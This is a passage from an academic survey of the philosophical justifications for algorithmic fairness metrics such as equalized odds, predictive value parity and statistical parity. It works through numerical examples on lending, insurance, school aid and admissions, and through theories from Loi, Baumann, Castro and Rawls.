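E(U | J = j, G = g) = E(U | J = j, G = g′) for all groups g and g′ and every level j.

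Fair equality of chances requires that equally deserving people have the same expected benefit, whatever their social group. People who deserve different amounts may have different expected benefits, so average benefits can still differ between groups.

Loi and colleagues defend the principle mainly by appealing to intuitions. It seems unfair if courts convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, or if 80% of needy boys get welfare assistance but only 70% of needy girls do. They think these judgments hold even if the disparity is caused by something reliably correlated with race or gender rather than by race or gender itself. They don't try to explain why inequality between groups matters.

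The theory has to limit which groups count. Cangiotti and Loi (2022) prove in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* that a deterministic procedure that makes mistakes cannot be fair to every possible group unless it gives everyone the same outcome. For example, suppose we count the bank's applicants as two groups, those with the features that lead the model to approve them and those without. Repayers in the first group are certain to get a loan and repayers in the second are certain not to, so the bank treats equally deserving members of the two groups as differently as possible.

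Cangiotti and Loi conclude that a theory of justice is not enough to determine what fairness to groups requires. Even if everyone agreed that repayers deserve loans, we would still need a reason to compare races rather than artificial groups. The principle's list of groups comes from facts about society, not from its account of what people deserve.

Loi and colleagues claim only that the principle is necessary for fairness, not that it is sufficient. A court could satisfy it and still be unfair, for example by not letting defendants speak. The principle also doesn't require that more deserving people get more. A court that convicted 80% of innocent defendants and 20% of guilty ones, at the same rates for every race, would satisfy the principle.

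### The two substitutions

To get equalized odds, let the true label be the justifier and the decision be the benefit, so that J = Y and U = Ŷ:

E(Ŷ | Y = y, G = g) = E(Ŷ | Y = y, G = g′).

The expected value of Ŷ is the chance of approval, so this is the familiar metric, which the bank passes.

Swapping the two variables, so that J = Ŷ and U = Y, gives predictive value parity:

E(Y | Ŷ = ŷ, G = g) = E(Y | Ŷ = ŷ, G = g′).

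The expected value of Y is the share of people who would repay. This share differs between the two groups' approved applicants, so the bank does not meet the condition.

These derivations are simpler than the 2019 derivations. They don't use Roemer's ranks, so they avoid the faulty step in the earlier proof of predictive value parity. They also don't need a separate principle that lets desert depend on the model, because J can be anything that justifies inequality, including a decision.

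The principle also compares expected benefits, whereas the earlier conditions compared whole distributions. This makes no difference when the benefit is all or nothing, but it can otherwise. Suppose every repayer in group A gets a $10,000 loan, while half the repayers in group B get $20,000 and the rest get nothing. The averages are equal, so the lender satisfies the new principle, even though only repayers in group B risk getting no loan. The article isn't entirely consistent about this, because the proofs in its appendix use the stricter condition on whole distributions.

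Loi and colleagues use a grading example to show how much predictive value parity and equalized odds can differ. A teacher grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. In both groups, two thirds of the A grades and two thirds of the B grades are correct, so the teacher satisfies predictive value parity. But the teacher gives an A to 200 of the 201 papers by Muslim students that deserve one, and to only 2 of the 102 papers by Buddhist students that do. If the grade is the benefit and the paper's quality is what justifies it, the relevant metric is equalized odds and the teacher is grossly unfair.

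Many decisions don't fit either substitution. Loi and colleagues call the cases where fairness requires one of the two metrics "highly special ones", because the decision and the true label must play exactly the right roles. They don't see this as a weakness, since it would also be useful to learn that neither metric is relevant. But the conditions for equalized odds are somewhat looser than they suggest. As the earlier analysis of payoffs showed, a loan can be worth different amounts to repayers and defaulters, provided its value doesn't also depend on their group.

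### Cash to keep children in school

Loi and colleagues illustrate equalized odds with a city that gives cash assistance to prevent children from leaving school early. They assume that, ideally, the money would go to all the children who would otherwise leave and to nobody else, and that it benefits every recipient equally. The benefit is then the decision, and the justifier is the true label, which records whether a child leaves school. If race is the only relevant group difference, the principle requires equalized odds.

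They admit that this has a counterintuitive side effect. Suppose that without help, 60 of 100 Black children and 30 of 100 white children would leave school. The city gives money to 80% of the children who would leave and 20% of those who would stay, whatever their race:

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 56 | 38 |
| Recipients who would have left | 48 (86%) | 24 (63%) |
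| Children refused | 44 | 62 |
| Refused children who would leave | 12 (27%) | 6 (10%) |

White recipients are less likely to need the money, and Black children whom the city refuses are more likely to leave school, so the city may seem to have a lower standard for white children. Loi and colleagues reply that violating either metric is somewhat counterintuitive, and that their theory gives a reason to accept one violation over the other. The reply is reasonable here, because each child who needs the money has the same 80% chance of getting it. White and Black recipients differ on average only because more Black children need help.

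A more practical problem is that the assistance is meant to change the label. If the money works, children who would have left will stay, and the records will show them as children who didn't need it. Suppose it works for all 48 Black and 24 white recipients who would have left. Then 56 of the 88 Black children who stay in school (64%) got money, compared with 38 of the 94 white children who stay (40%). The city treated equally needy children the same, but it would fail equalized odds on its own records.

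The justifier in this example must therefore be whether a child would leave without the money, which nobody can observe for the children who receive it. Loi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that predictions can affect outcomes, but set the problem aside. To solve it, the city would need evidence about what happens to similar children who don't receive the money, for example from a trial that gave it out at random.

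### Advice to racing drivers

The example for predictive value parity is a company that lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car. After a client has driven solo for ten hours, the company predicts whether the client would avoid a fatal crash in a race and recommends for or against racing. Survival is the benefit, so U = Y. Loi and colleagues suppose that clients advised to race deserve to survive, and that clients advised against it have no comparable claim if they race anyway. The recommendation is the justifier, so J = Ŷ.

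This moral view draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's discussion of warnings. In his example, people who ignored an adequate warning about the transport of hazardous material can't hold city officials liable for their injuries if the officials took all necessary precautions.

The racing example is better than the earlier oral exam example in at least one respect. A warning can change what people may reasonably complain about, whereas a prediction that a student will fail doesn't make the student less deserving of a pass. Someone who crashes after the company encouraged them to race has a grievance that someone who crashes after ignoring its warning does not.

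Even so, Loi and colleagues call their choice of moral theory ad hoc and say it is not fully plausible. The theory leaves out non-fatal injuries and the pleasure of racing, and they accept that a theory that included this pleasure might support a different metric. Suppose that, among both men and women, racing would kill one in 1,000 of the clients advised to race and one in 100 of those warned against it. The company satisfies predictive value parity even if it recommends racing to 80% of the men and 20% of the women. Yet 99% of the women it warned would have survived, and those who followed its advice missed the pleasure of racing.

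The half of the metric that concerns warned clients may also be impossible to test. If they all follow the advice, none of them race, and nobody finds out how many would have died.

Loi and colleagues say the principle would be useful even if no plausible moral theory ever supported predictive value parity, because it would show what would have to be true for the metric to matter. But they expect to find better examples and suggest insurance as one.

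### Insurance premiums

In *Fairness and Risk*, Baumann and Loi (2023) consider private insurance, in which people with similar risks agree to share the costs of bad luck. They assume that nobody expects low-risk clients to subsidize high-risk ones, so their argument doesn't cover public health insurance, which may be intended to provide such subsidies.

On this assumption, Baumann and Loi reject two of the usual metrics. Statistical parity would require men and women to pay the same average premium, which would force the safer group to subsidize the other. Equalized odds would compare clients who ended up with the same claims, so drivers who had accidents would be in a different category from equally risky drivers who didn't. They find this absurd, because the point of insurance is to share costs regardless of who turns out to be unlucky.

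Baumann and Loi argue instead that clients who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whatever their group. Suppose that men and women both pay $800 a year, but the men's expected claims are twice as high. The men then get twice as much cover for their money. Baumann and Loi compare the insurer to a baker who sells men twice as much bread as women for the same price.

This is predictive value parity with a premium in place of a yes-or-no prediction. Loi and colleagues fit it to their principle by treating the premium as the justifier and the claims as the benefit, reasoning that people who pay more deserve more from the insurer. This is much more plausible than treating a bank's refusal as a justifier, because the client has paid the premium, and paying for something is an ordinary way to become entitled to it.

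But Baumann and Loi apply the principle to insurance differently in a footnote explaining why fairness doesn't require statistical parity. There, they treat a client's risk as the justifier and the premium as the harm. Fairness then requires equally risky clients to pay the same premium on average, whatever their group. Both interpretations seem sensible, but they can lead to different conclusions about what is fair.

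Suppose an insurer has 100 male and 100 female clients. Expected claims are $1,000 for a high-risk client and $500 for a low-risk client. Of these clients, 60 men and 20 women are high-risk. The insurer charges each client a high or a low premium and puts 10% of each kind of client in the wrong category.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk clients who pay the high premium | 90% | 90% |
| Low-risk clients who pay the high premium | 10% | 10% |
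| Average expected claims of those who pay the high premium | $966 | $846 |
| Average expected claims of those who pay the low premium | $571 | $514 |

If risk justifies the premium, the insurer is fair, because equally risky men and women have the same chance of paying the high premium. If the premium justifies the cover, the insurer is unfair to women, who get less cover than men at either price. The principle doesn't determine which description is right. Baumann and Loi give a practical reason for comparing people who pay the same premium. Insurers know what each client pays but can't observe an individual's true risk.

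They tested the metric on data from 678,013 French car liability policies. A model that ignored the car's age charged owners of cars less than ten years old more, relative to their claims, than owners of older cars. Adding the car's age to the model removed this systematic difference and slightly improved the predictions.

The test shows how an insurer could check for this kind of unfairness, but owners of old cars are hardly a socially salient group. The same remedy would be harder to use for gender, because the European Court of Justice has barred private insurers from using gender to set prices since 2012. An EU insurer that found it was overcharging women could not simply add gender to its model.

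### Equal chances for equal claims

Philosopher Sune Holm has tried to justify the metrics with a different principle, John Broome's view that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a reason to give someone something because we owe it to them, for example because they need it. If two patients have equally strong claims to a single kidney, a hospital can't satisfy both. It could treat them equally by throwing the kidney away, but that would help nobody. Broome recommends a lottery, which at least gives them equal chances.

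Holm interprets the metrics as ways of giving equal chances to people with equal claims. A bank can't reliably tell who will repay, so it can't satisfy every repayer's claim to a loan, but it can give repayers equal chances. On this interpretation, the metrics differ only in who counts as having equal claims. For equalized odds, it is people with the same true label, and for predictive value parity, it is people with the same prediction. Holm prefers to base claims on true labels, which favors comparing error rates.

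Castro and Loi (2023), in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, object that equal group rates don't give individuals equal chances. Our bank approves 80% of repayers in each group, but no repayer has an 80% chance of a loan. The bank's model, like many such systems, is deterministic, so an applicant's data fully determine the result. In group A, 48 repayers were certain to be approved and 12 were certain to be refused.

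Castro and Loi add that a random element would not solve the problem. Suppose that, among applicants who would repay, a lender gives Black women and white men a 60% chance of approval, and Black men and white women a 100% chance. If the four groups are the same size, men, women, Black people and white people all have an approval rate of 80%. But a Black woman has a much lower chance of approval than a Black man or a white woman.

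This is a strong objection to Holm's argument, since Broome's lottery is fair because of the chances it gives each patient. Fair equality of chances avoids the objection because it requires less, concerning only the average prospects of equally deserving members of a group. Loi and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from Broome's view. They could also treat Black women as a separate group, since they allow socially salient combinations of traits to count.

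But someone the bank wrongly refuses may wonder why the average should matter to them. *The Representative Individuals Approach to Fair Machine Learning*, also by Castro and Loi, answers by treating the group rate as the chance of a hypothetical person who represents a social role, such as a woman who will repay. On this account, we owe it to actual people that their representative has an appropriate chance. Castro and Loi concede that this is less immediately intuitive than other approaches. The 12 refused repayers in group A would have to accept that the bank treated them fairly because a hypothetical person like them had an 80% chance of getting a loan.

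In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), Clinton Castro tries to defend Holm's use of Broome by looking at causes instead. He argues that a lottery can be fair even if its result is determined in advance, provided nobody lost for the wrong kind of reason. If a patient with friends at the hospital wins the kidney, we should ask whether the losers would have won if they had had friends there.

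Castro illustrates this test with a simplified law school. A white male applicant has a college grade average of 3.5 and an admission test score of 150. The school's model predicts a first-year average of 3.8, above its cutoff of 3.7, and admits him. Suppose a causal model shows that if he had been a Black woman with the same ability and conscientiousness, the grade average would have been 3.0 and the test score 145. The predicted average would then have been 3.5, and the school would have rejected the application. If ability and conscientiousness are the only things that give an applicant a claim to a place, the system is unfair.

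Under this approach, unequal error rates are evidence that a system may be sensitive to race or gender, but fairness does not consist in equal rates. This gives up Holm's aim of showing that the metrics themselves express a principle of fairness. It also requires a causal model of how race and gender affect people's qualifications, which is much harder to obtain than a confusion table.

### Is it still equality of opportunity?

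Fair equality of chances derives from the economic models. If J is effort and G includes every circumstance, it is a version of the condition that Heidari and colleagues called Rawlsian, but uses averages instead of distributions. In a footnote, Loi and colleagues say the 2019 framework is limited because it treats accountability as the only possible justification of inequality.

Removing that limit makes some of the moral assumptions more plausible. For example, setting D = Y for the school program in the 2019 framework would imply that children are accountable for being likely to leave school, but under the new theory they can deserve the money simply because they need it.

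But distributing money according to need isn't equality of opportunity in any sense that philosophers usually discuss. The children aren't competing for a desirable position, and the city doesn't have to decide which of their disadvantages they are responsible for. J can come from almost any theory of just outcomes, including non-egalitarian ones.

In the conference poster *Fair Equality of Chances*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari call their view a "second-order theory", an account of what makes an imperfect procedure fair once we know what just outcomes would be. That description is more accurate than calling it a theory of equality of opportunity. The view applies to a competition if we add a view about who deserves to win, but it doesn't include one.

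In Williams's warrior society, examiners who judge candidates accurately satisfy the principle if J is current fighting ability, but violate it if J is natural talent and willingness to use that talent, because equally gifted children of the poor are too badly nourished to pass. The difference between formal equality of opportunity and Rawls's version therefore becomes a difference in the choice of J, and someone can use the principle without accepting either version.

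The new theory thus unifies the two metrics better than the 2019 framework did, but its unifying principle is no longer equality of opportunity. The principle also has limited independent support. Besides giving intuitive examples, Loi and colleagues defend it by pointing out that it fits well with equalized odds and predictive value parity. This would not persuade someone who doubts that those metrics have anything to do with fairness.

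## Frameworks built on distributive justice in general

If the unifying principle need not be equality of opportunity, it may not need to require equality at all. Theories of distributive justice concern how to distribute benefits and burdens, and many of them do not aim at equal shares. Baumann and colleagues, including Michele Loi, criticize the 2019 framework for covering only criteria that require equality between groups. The criticism holds for the framework's four derivations, but its experiment with crime data aimed to raise the utility of the worse-off group.

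They object to the standard metrics mainly because a decision maker can satisfy a demand for equality by leveling down, and because the metrics usually compare decisions rather than their consequences. Their own framework therefore leaves open both how to value consequences and how to distribute them.

### Metrics as settings

An auditor who uses the framework begins by deciding what each outcome is worth to the person affected. A lender's decision ŷ (1 for approval) and an applicant's true label y give four possible outcomes, each with its own value w:

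u = w₁₁ŷy + w₁₀ŷ(1 − y) + w₀₁(1 − ŷ)y + w₀₀(1 − ŷ)(1 − y).

The formula selects the value that applies. In a lending example in his dissertation, Baumann assigns 10 to a loan that the borrower repays and −5 to one that ends in default, which leaves the borrower in debt. He assigns −1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, assuming they can borrow elsewhere, and 0 to refusing someone who would have defaulted. With these values, applicants at our bank average 4.28 in group A and 1.64 in group B.

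The auditor then chooses which groups to compare. Baumann and colleagues say these should be socially salient groups, and that belonging to one should plausibly help cause unequal predictions or outcomes, even if only indirectly.

The "claim differentiator", J, comes next. It has the same role as the justifier in fair equality of chances, except that the auditor may decide that some values of J do not matter. The companion paper *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) describes effort in the 2019 framework as one view of what gives people a claim.

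Finally, the auditor chooses a pattern of justice. If the pattern is equality, the condition has the same formula as fair equality of chances, and the standard metrics follow from particular settings. In every row below, the values must be the same for both groups.

| Metric | Whose average benefits must match | What the values must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone's | Approval is worth the same to repayers and defaulters, and so is refusal, but approval and refusal differ |
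| Equalized odds | People with the same true label | Approval makes some difference to repayers and to defaulters |
| Equal opportunity | Repayers only | Approval makes some difference to repayers |
| Predictive value parity | People with the same decision | Being a repayer makes some difference under approval and under refusal |
| Accuracy parity | Everyone's | All correct decisions are worth one amount and all wrong ones another |

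Accuracy parity is not on Baumann and colleagues' list, but it fits their formula.

The derivation of predictive value parity is more natural here than in the 2019 framework. Among approved applicants, a group's average benefit is

w₁₀ + (w₁₁ − w₁₀) × P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, Z = z).

With the dissertation's values, this is −5 plus 15 times the positive predictive value, or about 7.9 in group A and 4.5 in group B. The averages can be equal only if the predictive values are equal. In the 2019 derivation, creditworthy applicants whom the bank refused counted as the winners. Here they lose 1 each, and we can still derive the metric. But we must still assume that everyone the bank refuses has an equal claim, which is as hard to accept as before.

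The equal opportunity metric also has two possible justifications. One is that defaulters have no claim that matters. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, describe another, in which defaulters are equally well off whether or not they get the loan. Defaulters' approval rates then don't affect anyone's benefit, so we can ignore those rates without denying that defaulters have claims.

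### Patterns other than equality

Baumann and colleagues formalize three alternatives to equality:

- Maximin chooses the decision rule under which the worse-off group has the highest possible average utility.
- Prioritarianism maximizes k times the worse-off group's average plus the better-off group's average, where k is greater than 1.
- Sufficientarianism requires every group's average to reach some minimum, t, and allows any inequality above it.

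To see how they differ, suppose the bank is considering two changes. It could refuse 24 more of group A's repayers. Or it could move ten loans from group A to group B, taking them from seven repayers and three defaulters and giving them to four repayers and six defaulters. Using the dissertation's values and comparing all applicants, we get:

| Policy | Group A average | Group B average | Lower average | Weighted sum with k = 2 |
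|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 4.28 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 7.56 |
| Refuse 24 more repayers in group A | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 4.92 |
| Move ten loans to group B | 3.66 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 7.22 |

Equality selects the second policy, which hurts group A and helps nobody. Maximin selects the third, because group B gains a little. Prioritarianism with k = 2 keeps the current model, because group A would lose much more than group B would gain. If k is above about 4.4, it favors moving the loans. A minimum of 1.5 permits all three policies, while a minimum of 1.7 permits only the third.

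Moving the loans would also leave the bank approving 93% of group B's repayers but only 68% of group A's, a gap that maximin doesn't take into account. A repayer in group A could object that an equally creditworthy person in group B has a much better chance of approval. This is a complaint about equality of opportunity, and Rawls would not let maximin override it because, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp explain, his principle of fair equality of opportunity takes precedence over benefiting the least advantaged.

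Baumann and colleagues also suggest combining equality with a separate floor for each group, set at what the group would have had without a fairness requirement. This would rule out leveling down, but it would also stop the bank from moving loans to group B at group A's expense.

### A cancer drug and a German bank

The main case study concerns an expensive new cancer drug. In the dissertation's version, every patient will die within a year, and the drug can improve that year. The values are in disability-adjusted life years, a measure of lost health. Treatment without side effects is worth 0, no treatment −0.4, and treatment with side effects −0.8. Because of the cost, the hospital treats only patients with a more than 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Minority patients are more prone to side effects because the clinical trials did not represent them well, so fewer of them qualify.

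Requiring statistical parity on the ground that all the patients have an equal claim to the drug could harm some of them. A patient with a 50% chance of avoiding side effects has an expected loss of 0.4 with or without the drug, and anyone with a lower chance is better off without it. To reach parity by treating more minority patients, the hospital would have to include people it expects to harm.

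Parity can even harm both groups. Suppose 70 of 100 majority patients and 30 of 100 minority patients have an 80% chance of avoiding side effects, and the rest have a 40% chance. The hospital's rule gives an average loss of 0.232 in the majority and 0.328 in the minority. If the hospital instead treated 50 patients in each group, the losses would rise to 0.280 and 0.344. The gap would shrink only because the majority's loss would rise more than the minority's.

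Baumann and colleagues propose maximin for this case, but with their numbers it wouldn't change anything, because the hospital's cutoff is already the best one for patients in each group. The example is a good argument against statistical parity but does little to show what maximin adds. The minority in the example is also worse off because of how researchers ran the trials, and no choice of cutoff can repair that injustice.

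The lending example uses a public dataset of German borrowers and a model that predicts repayment. The bank earns 10% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount on a default, so it profits only from applicants who are at least 91% likely to repay. With the dissertation's values, borrowers can expect to gain from a loan if their chance of repaying is above about 31%. The bank would therefore expect to lose money on many loans that borrowers could expect to benefit from.

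In the example, representatives of the borrowers decide that only people who would repay have a claim, and choose maximin. The fairness score is then the average utility of male or female repayers, whichever is lower. Baumann and his co-authors tested about 160,000 combinations of lending rules for men and women and plotted the score against the bank's profit. The most profitable rule left female repayers worse off than male ones. Most of the rules on the frontier, where neither fairness nor profit could improve without reducing the other, would lose the bank money. The researchers suggest that the parties might agree on one of the profitable rules with a high fairness score, but say the framework offers no principled way to make this final choice.

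Because only repayers count, the harm of default, −5, drops out of the fairness score, which they don't discuss. A repayer gets 10 if approved and −1 if refused, so a group's average is 11 times its true positive rate, minus 1. Maximizing the score therefore means raising the lower true positive rate, and lending to everyone achieves the maximum of 10. At our bank, this would raise the score from 7.8 to 10 while causing 110 defaults. Although the example is meant to account for what happens to borrowers, only the bank's need for profit protects them from loans they can't repay.

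### Justice for individuals, fairness for groups

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), who all helped develop the group formulas, raise a deeper problem with them in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* Most theories of distributive justice are about what individuals should receive, and a group average can hide how individuals fare.

Suppose everyone needs 10 units of food to survive. In one group, 95 people have 10.1 units and five have nothing. In another, 95 people have 9.9 units and five have 20. The first group's average is about 9.6, so it fails the sufficientarian formula, although 95% of its members survive. The second group's average is about 10.4, so it passes, although 95% of its members starve.

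Maximin has a similar problem. If the worst-off individuals belong to a group with many rich members, a rule that maximizes the average of the worse-off group may not help them.

Hertweck and colleagues instead think that fairness metrics, as in fair equality of chances, are meant to test whether a system's departures from justice fall unfairly on particular groups. An auditor therefore needs one test for how close a system comes to justice and another for how its departures are spread across groups.

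What counts as a failure depends on the theory of justice. For sufficientarianism, they propose that the same share of each group should reach the threshold. For maximin, one of their proposals is that members of each group should be equally likely to be among the worst-off 5% of the population. Suppose six workers, three from each of two groups, earn €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60 an hour. Under maximin alone, it doesn't matter who earns what, since the lowest wage is always €10. But if the three lowest-paid workers all belong to one group, and the groups have the same talents and motivation, this suggests unequal opportunities.

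On this view, equality of opportunity can still explain why errors should not fall mainly on one group, but it is no longer the theory of who should get what. Even in this role, Hertweck and colleagues allow an alternative, limiting how badly each group does without requiring equality.

### Many theories, one formula

Their sufficientarian test can produce one of the standard metrics. Suppose justice requires that no applicant end up with less than 0 on the dissertation's scale. Repayers who get loans meet this standard, as do defaulters who are refused them, but everyone the bank misjudges falls below it. The test then requires the share of correct decisions to be the same in each group, which is accuracy parity.

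The 2019 framework derived the same metric from equality of opportunity. Statistical parity can also be derived from more than one principle. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that it can also be read as equality of outcomes, and a sufficientarian can reach it if a loan is exactly what lifts a person above the threshold for having enough.

So a successful derivation doesn't show which theory lies behind a metric. Suppose the bank approves loans for equal shares of both groups, but fewer members of group B choose to take them. Someone who wants equal outcomes may still object to the resulting gap in loans, while someone who wants equal opportunity may not. Both could have supported statistical parity for the bank's decisions, for different reasons.

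Deriving the metrics from equality of opportunity is not enough to show that it is their foundation, because they can also be derived from rival theories. This doesn't undermine the claim that equality of opportunity can justify a metric when its premises hold.

One theory can also support several metrics. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, following earlier work by Buijsman, get different metrics from Rawls's theory in different settings. For loans, they recommend equal false positive rates. For hiring, they think fair equality of opportunity takes priority and requires a causal metric, which is met when an applicant's socio-economic status has no effect on their chances.

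This result is awkward for the 2019 framework. When Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply Rawls's principle of equality of opportunity directly, they get a causal condition that is not one of the four main metrics. For loans, they recommend one of the two conditions in equalized odds, but they derive it from Rawls's concern for the least advantaged, not from equality of opportunity.

They admit that Buijsman's argument appeals to Rawls's influence rather than defending him against his rivals. They also doubt that a single metric can usually capture a conception of fairness. For example, a company that hired by lottery could satisfy statistical parity, but the procedure would still seem unfair because it ignored merit.

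Some theories of justice don't fit any of these formulas. According to the philosopher Robert Nozick, people are entitled to what they have if they acquired it legitimately, however unequal the result. Baumann and colleagues concede that they don't know how to express such a theory as a fairness criterion. Their framework covers theories in which justice depends on the pattern of a distribution rather than on how it came about.

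### Predictions and decisions

All these frameworks treat fairness metrics as standards for distributing benefits. Kuppler and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, object that this treats two separate steps as one. An institution first predicts something it can't yet observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and then uses the prediction to decide who gets a scarce good. They think fairness is a property of the prediction and justice is a property of the rule for allocating the good.

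For them, a prediction algorithm is fair if its errors don't depend systematically on people's characteristics. They call this error fairness and argue that comparing groups can't guarantee it. An allocation rule is just if it comes close to a well-supported principle, which might be based on equality, desert, need or efficiency. A bank that lends to the applicants most likely to repay may have a just rule based on desert, yet treat women unfairly because its model underestimates their chances of repaying.

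Fabian Beigang makes a similar distinction in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2022). Predictions can be systematically wrong about a group and decisions can distribute goods unjustly, and he thinks these problems need different solutions. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz also separate the two steps in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, but they apply the word "fair" to the whole decision system, because predictions affect people's lives only through decisions.

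Fair predictions can lead to an unjust allocation. Suppose an employment agency has 60 training places for 100 men and 100 women who are looking for work. It predicts without error that 20 of the men and 60 of the women need help and that the others will find jobs anyway. These predictions satisfy equalized odds, accuracy parity and predictive value parity. But the agency wants impressive success rates, so it gives all the places to people who don't need them.

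Baumann and colleagues restate the metrics for decisions, in a framework that applies whether a person or an algorithm decides. This answers the objection that the metrics can only describe predictions, but it doesn't ensure a just allocation.

Suppose the agency gives its 60 places to people who would have found work anyway, choosing 40 of the 80 such men and 20 of the 40 such women. Its decisions satisfy equalized odds, because men and women with the same need have the same chance of a place. They would also satisfy it if the agency instead gave the places to 15 of the 20 men and 45 of the 60 women who need help.

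Maximin does distinguish between these allocations if training is worth 1 to people who need it and 0 to everyone else. Among those who need help, the average benefit is 0 for both men and women under the agency's policy and 0.75 for both under the alternative. This result doesn't depend on equality between men and women, but on valuing the training by need, a judgment the auditor has to make.

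## Disagreement over which doctrine each metric expresses

Several theories can yield the same metric, so people can disagree about which theory a metric expresses. In 2021, Falaah Arif Khan, Eleni Manis and Julia Stoyanovich wrote that statistical parity and equalized odds put Rawls's principle into practice. But in 2022, they reported "critical mistakes" in the 2019 framework and denied that statistical parity, equalized odds or accuracy parity expresses Rawls's principle.

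### A scheme with two axes

The 2022 scheme distinguishes versions of equality of opportunity based on fair contests, which involve a single decision, from those based on fair life chances. It also separates backward-facing doctrines, which concern what people have done or suffered before the decision, from forward-facing ones, which concern how they will do afterwards.

| | Backward-facing | Forward-facing |
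|---|---|---|
| Fair contests | Formal: reward the qualifications people already have | Formal-plus: estimate accurately how well people will perform |
| Fair life chances | Luck egalitarian: correct for past bad luck, then reward effort | Rawls: give equally talented people equal prospects of future success |

Only the doctrines in the top row get metrics. Computer scientists have usually translated formal equality of opportunity as "fairness through blindness", which means removing race, gender and similar features from the data. In 2021, the three researchers praised Ban the Box, a US campaign that applies this idea to hiring by stopping employers from asking about criminal records at the first stage. By 2022 they were citing a field experiment in which the policy backfired. Employers who couldn't see criminal records guessed who had one, which hurt young Black men without a record and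 helped white applicants with one.

Arif Khan and colleagues therefore prefer calibration and predictive value parity as a stronger translation. They treat the score as a measure of relevant merit, so people with the same score should have the same chance of a good outcome, whatever their group.

The formal-plus view comes from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's book *Bottlenecks* (2014). Fishkin returns to Williams's warrior society and supposes that the test of military prowess is inaccurate. If the test predictably underestimates some groups, a fair contest would give their members bonus points. The points would serve to identify who will fight best, not to compensate for a hard childhood. Arif Khan and colleagues think that both equal error rates and the equal opportunity metric of Hardt and his co-authors capture this view.

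### One admissions office, four doctrines

The 2022 paper illustrates the scheme with a college that admits students on a single test score. Groups A and B have the same innate talent, but group A scores lower because of circumstances. The paper uses curves without numbers, so suppose that the college has 40 places and each group has 100 applicants, with scores spread evenly from 400 to 600 in group A and from 500 to 700 in group B. Suppose also that a student from group A does as well at college as a student from group B who scored 40 points higher.

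| Doctrine | Cutoff, group A | Cutoff, group B | Admitted from A | Admitted from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 620 | 620 | 0 | 40 |
| Formal-plus | 590 | 630 | 5 | 35 |
| Luck egalitarian | 560 | 660 | 20 | 20 |
| Rawls | 560 | 660 | 20, with extra support | 20 |

Under the formal doctrine, everyone faces the same cutoff. The college never looks at group membership, but it admits nobody from group A.

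Under formal-plus, the college adds 40 points to group A's scores and then takes the 40 best applicants. The result depends on how large the test's error is. If the test predicted equally well for both groups, the college would add no points and the formal result would stand. If the whole 100-point gap were test error, the college would admit 20 from each group.

The luck egalitarian college follows Roemer in measuring effort by a person's rank within their group, so it treats two people at the 80th percentile of different groups as having made the same effort. It admits the top fifth of each group. This happens to satisfy statistical parity, a metric that the 2022 scheme doesn't assign to any doctrine.

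The Rawlsian college admits the same students but also gives those from group A tutoring and scholarships. Without this help, these students would have to work much harder than their classmates to succeed and would be at a disadvantage again in the next competition.

Arif Khan and colleagues call their versions of Rawls's doctrine and luck egalitarianism modern reinterpretations. Their version of Rawls is very loose, because it takes the same percentile as evidence of equal talent, while their luck egalitarian version takes it as evidence of equal effort. Someone could be at the 80th percentile through great talent and little work, or the reverse. Luck egalitarians and Rawls disagree about these people, but the example treats them alike until the scholarships are awarded.

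### Bonus points and equal error rates

Formal-plus does not guarantee equal error rates, even when the college corrects the test perfectly. Suppose that students succeed at this college if and only if their corrected score, including any bonus, is at least 600. Then 20 applicants from group A and 50 from group B would succeed. The formal-plus college admits 5 of those 20 and 35 of those 50, so its true positive rates are 25% for group A and 70% for group B.

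To make the rates roughly equal, the college would have to admit about 11 applicants from group A and 29 from group B. It would replace six people from group B with six from group A who all have lower corrected scores. Fishkin's bonus points are meant to find the best performers, so this isn't his policy, though it may be a good one.

The bank from earlier sections is the opposite case. Its error rates are equal across groups, but members of group A are more likely to repay than members of group B with the same prediction. The model therefore underestimates group A's likelihood of repayment relative to group B's. An adviser who followed Fishkin would give group A the bonus, even though the bank already satisfies equalized odds.

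Calibration seems a better match for the bonus points, because it requires that people with the same score go on to do equally well. Arif Khan and colleagues have some grounds for their choice, since they also describe formal-plus as the view that a test's errors should not depend on group. But this requirement can conflict with the aim of predicting accurately when base rates differ.

The time axis has a similar problem. Arif Khan and colleagues say that the makers of COMPAS, who defended it by its calibration, took the backward-facing view that a score should reward or punish past behavior, and that ProPublica, which pointed to error rates, wanted accurate estimates of future crime. But calibration and error rates both compare predictions with what defendants did after they were scored, so the distinction between past and future doesn't separate the two metrics. This also weakens the scheme's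 explanation of why the metrics conflict, which relies on that distinction.

### What Rawls's principle regulates

The scheme's separation of Rawls from the metrics is better supported. Rawls's principle applies to the institutions that shape people's prospects from childhood onward. Khan and colleagues summarize it as "Equally talented babies should have equal life prospects."

The bank's confusion table doesn't show why group B repays less often. Bad schools would clearly violate Rawls's principle, while a preference for risky ventures might not, yet every metric would have the same value in both cases.

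Khan and colleagues made the related point in 2021 that by the time a model makes a decision, it is "already too late" to provide the opportunities Rawls had in mind. A bank can approve or refuse a 40-year-old applicant's loan, but it can't improve the schooling they had as a child. Approving the loan might be kind or even just, but the applicant would still have had worse prospects since birth than equally talented people.

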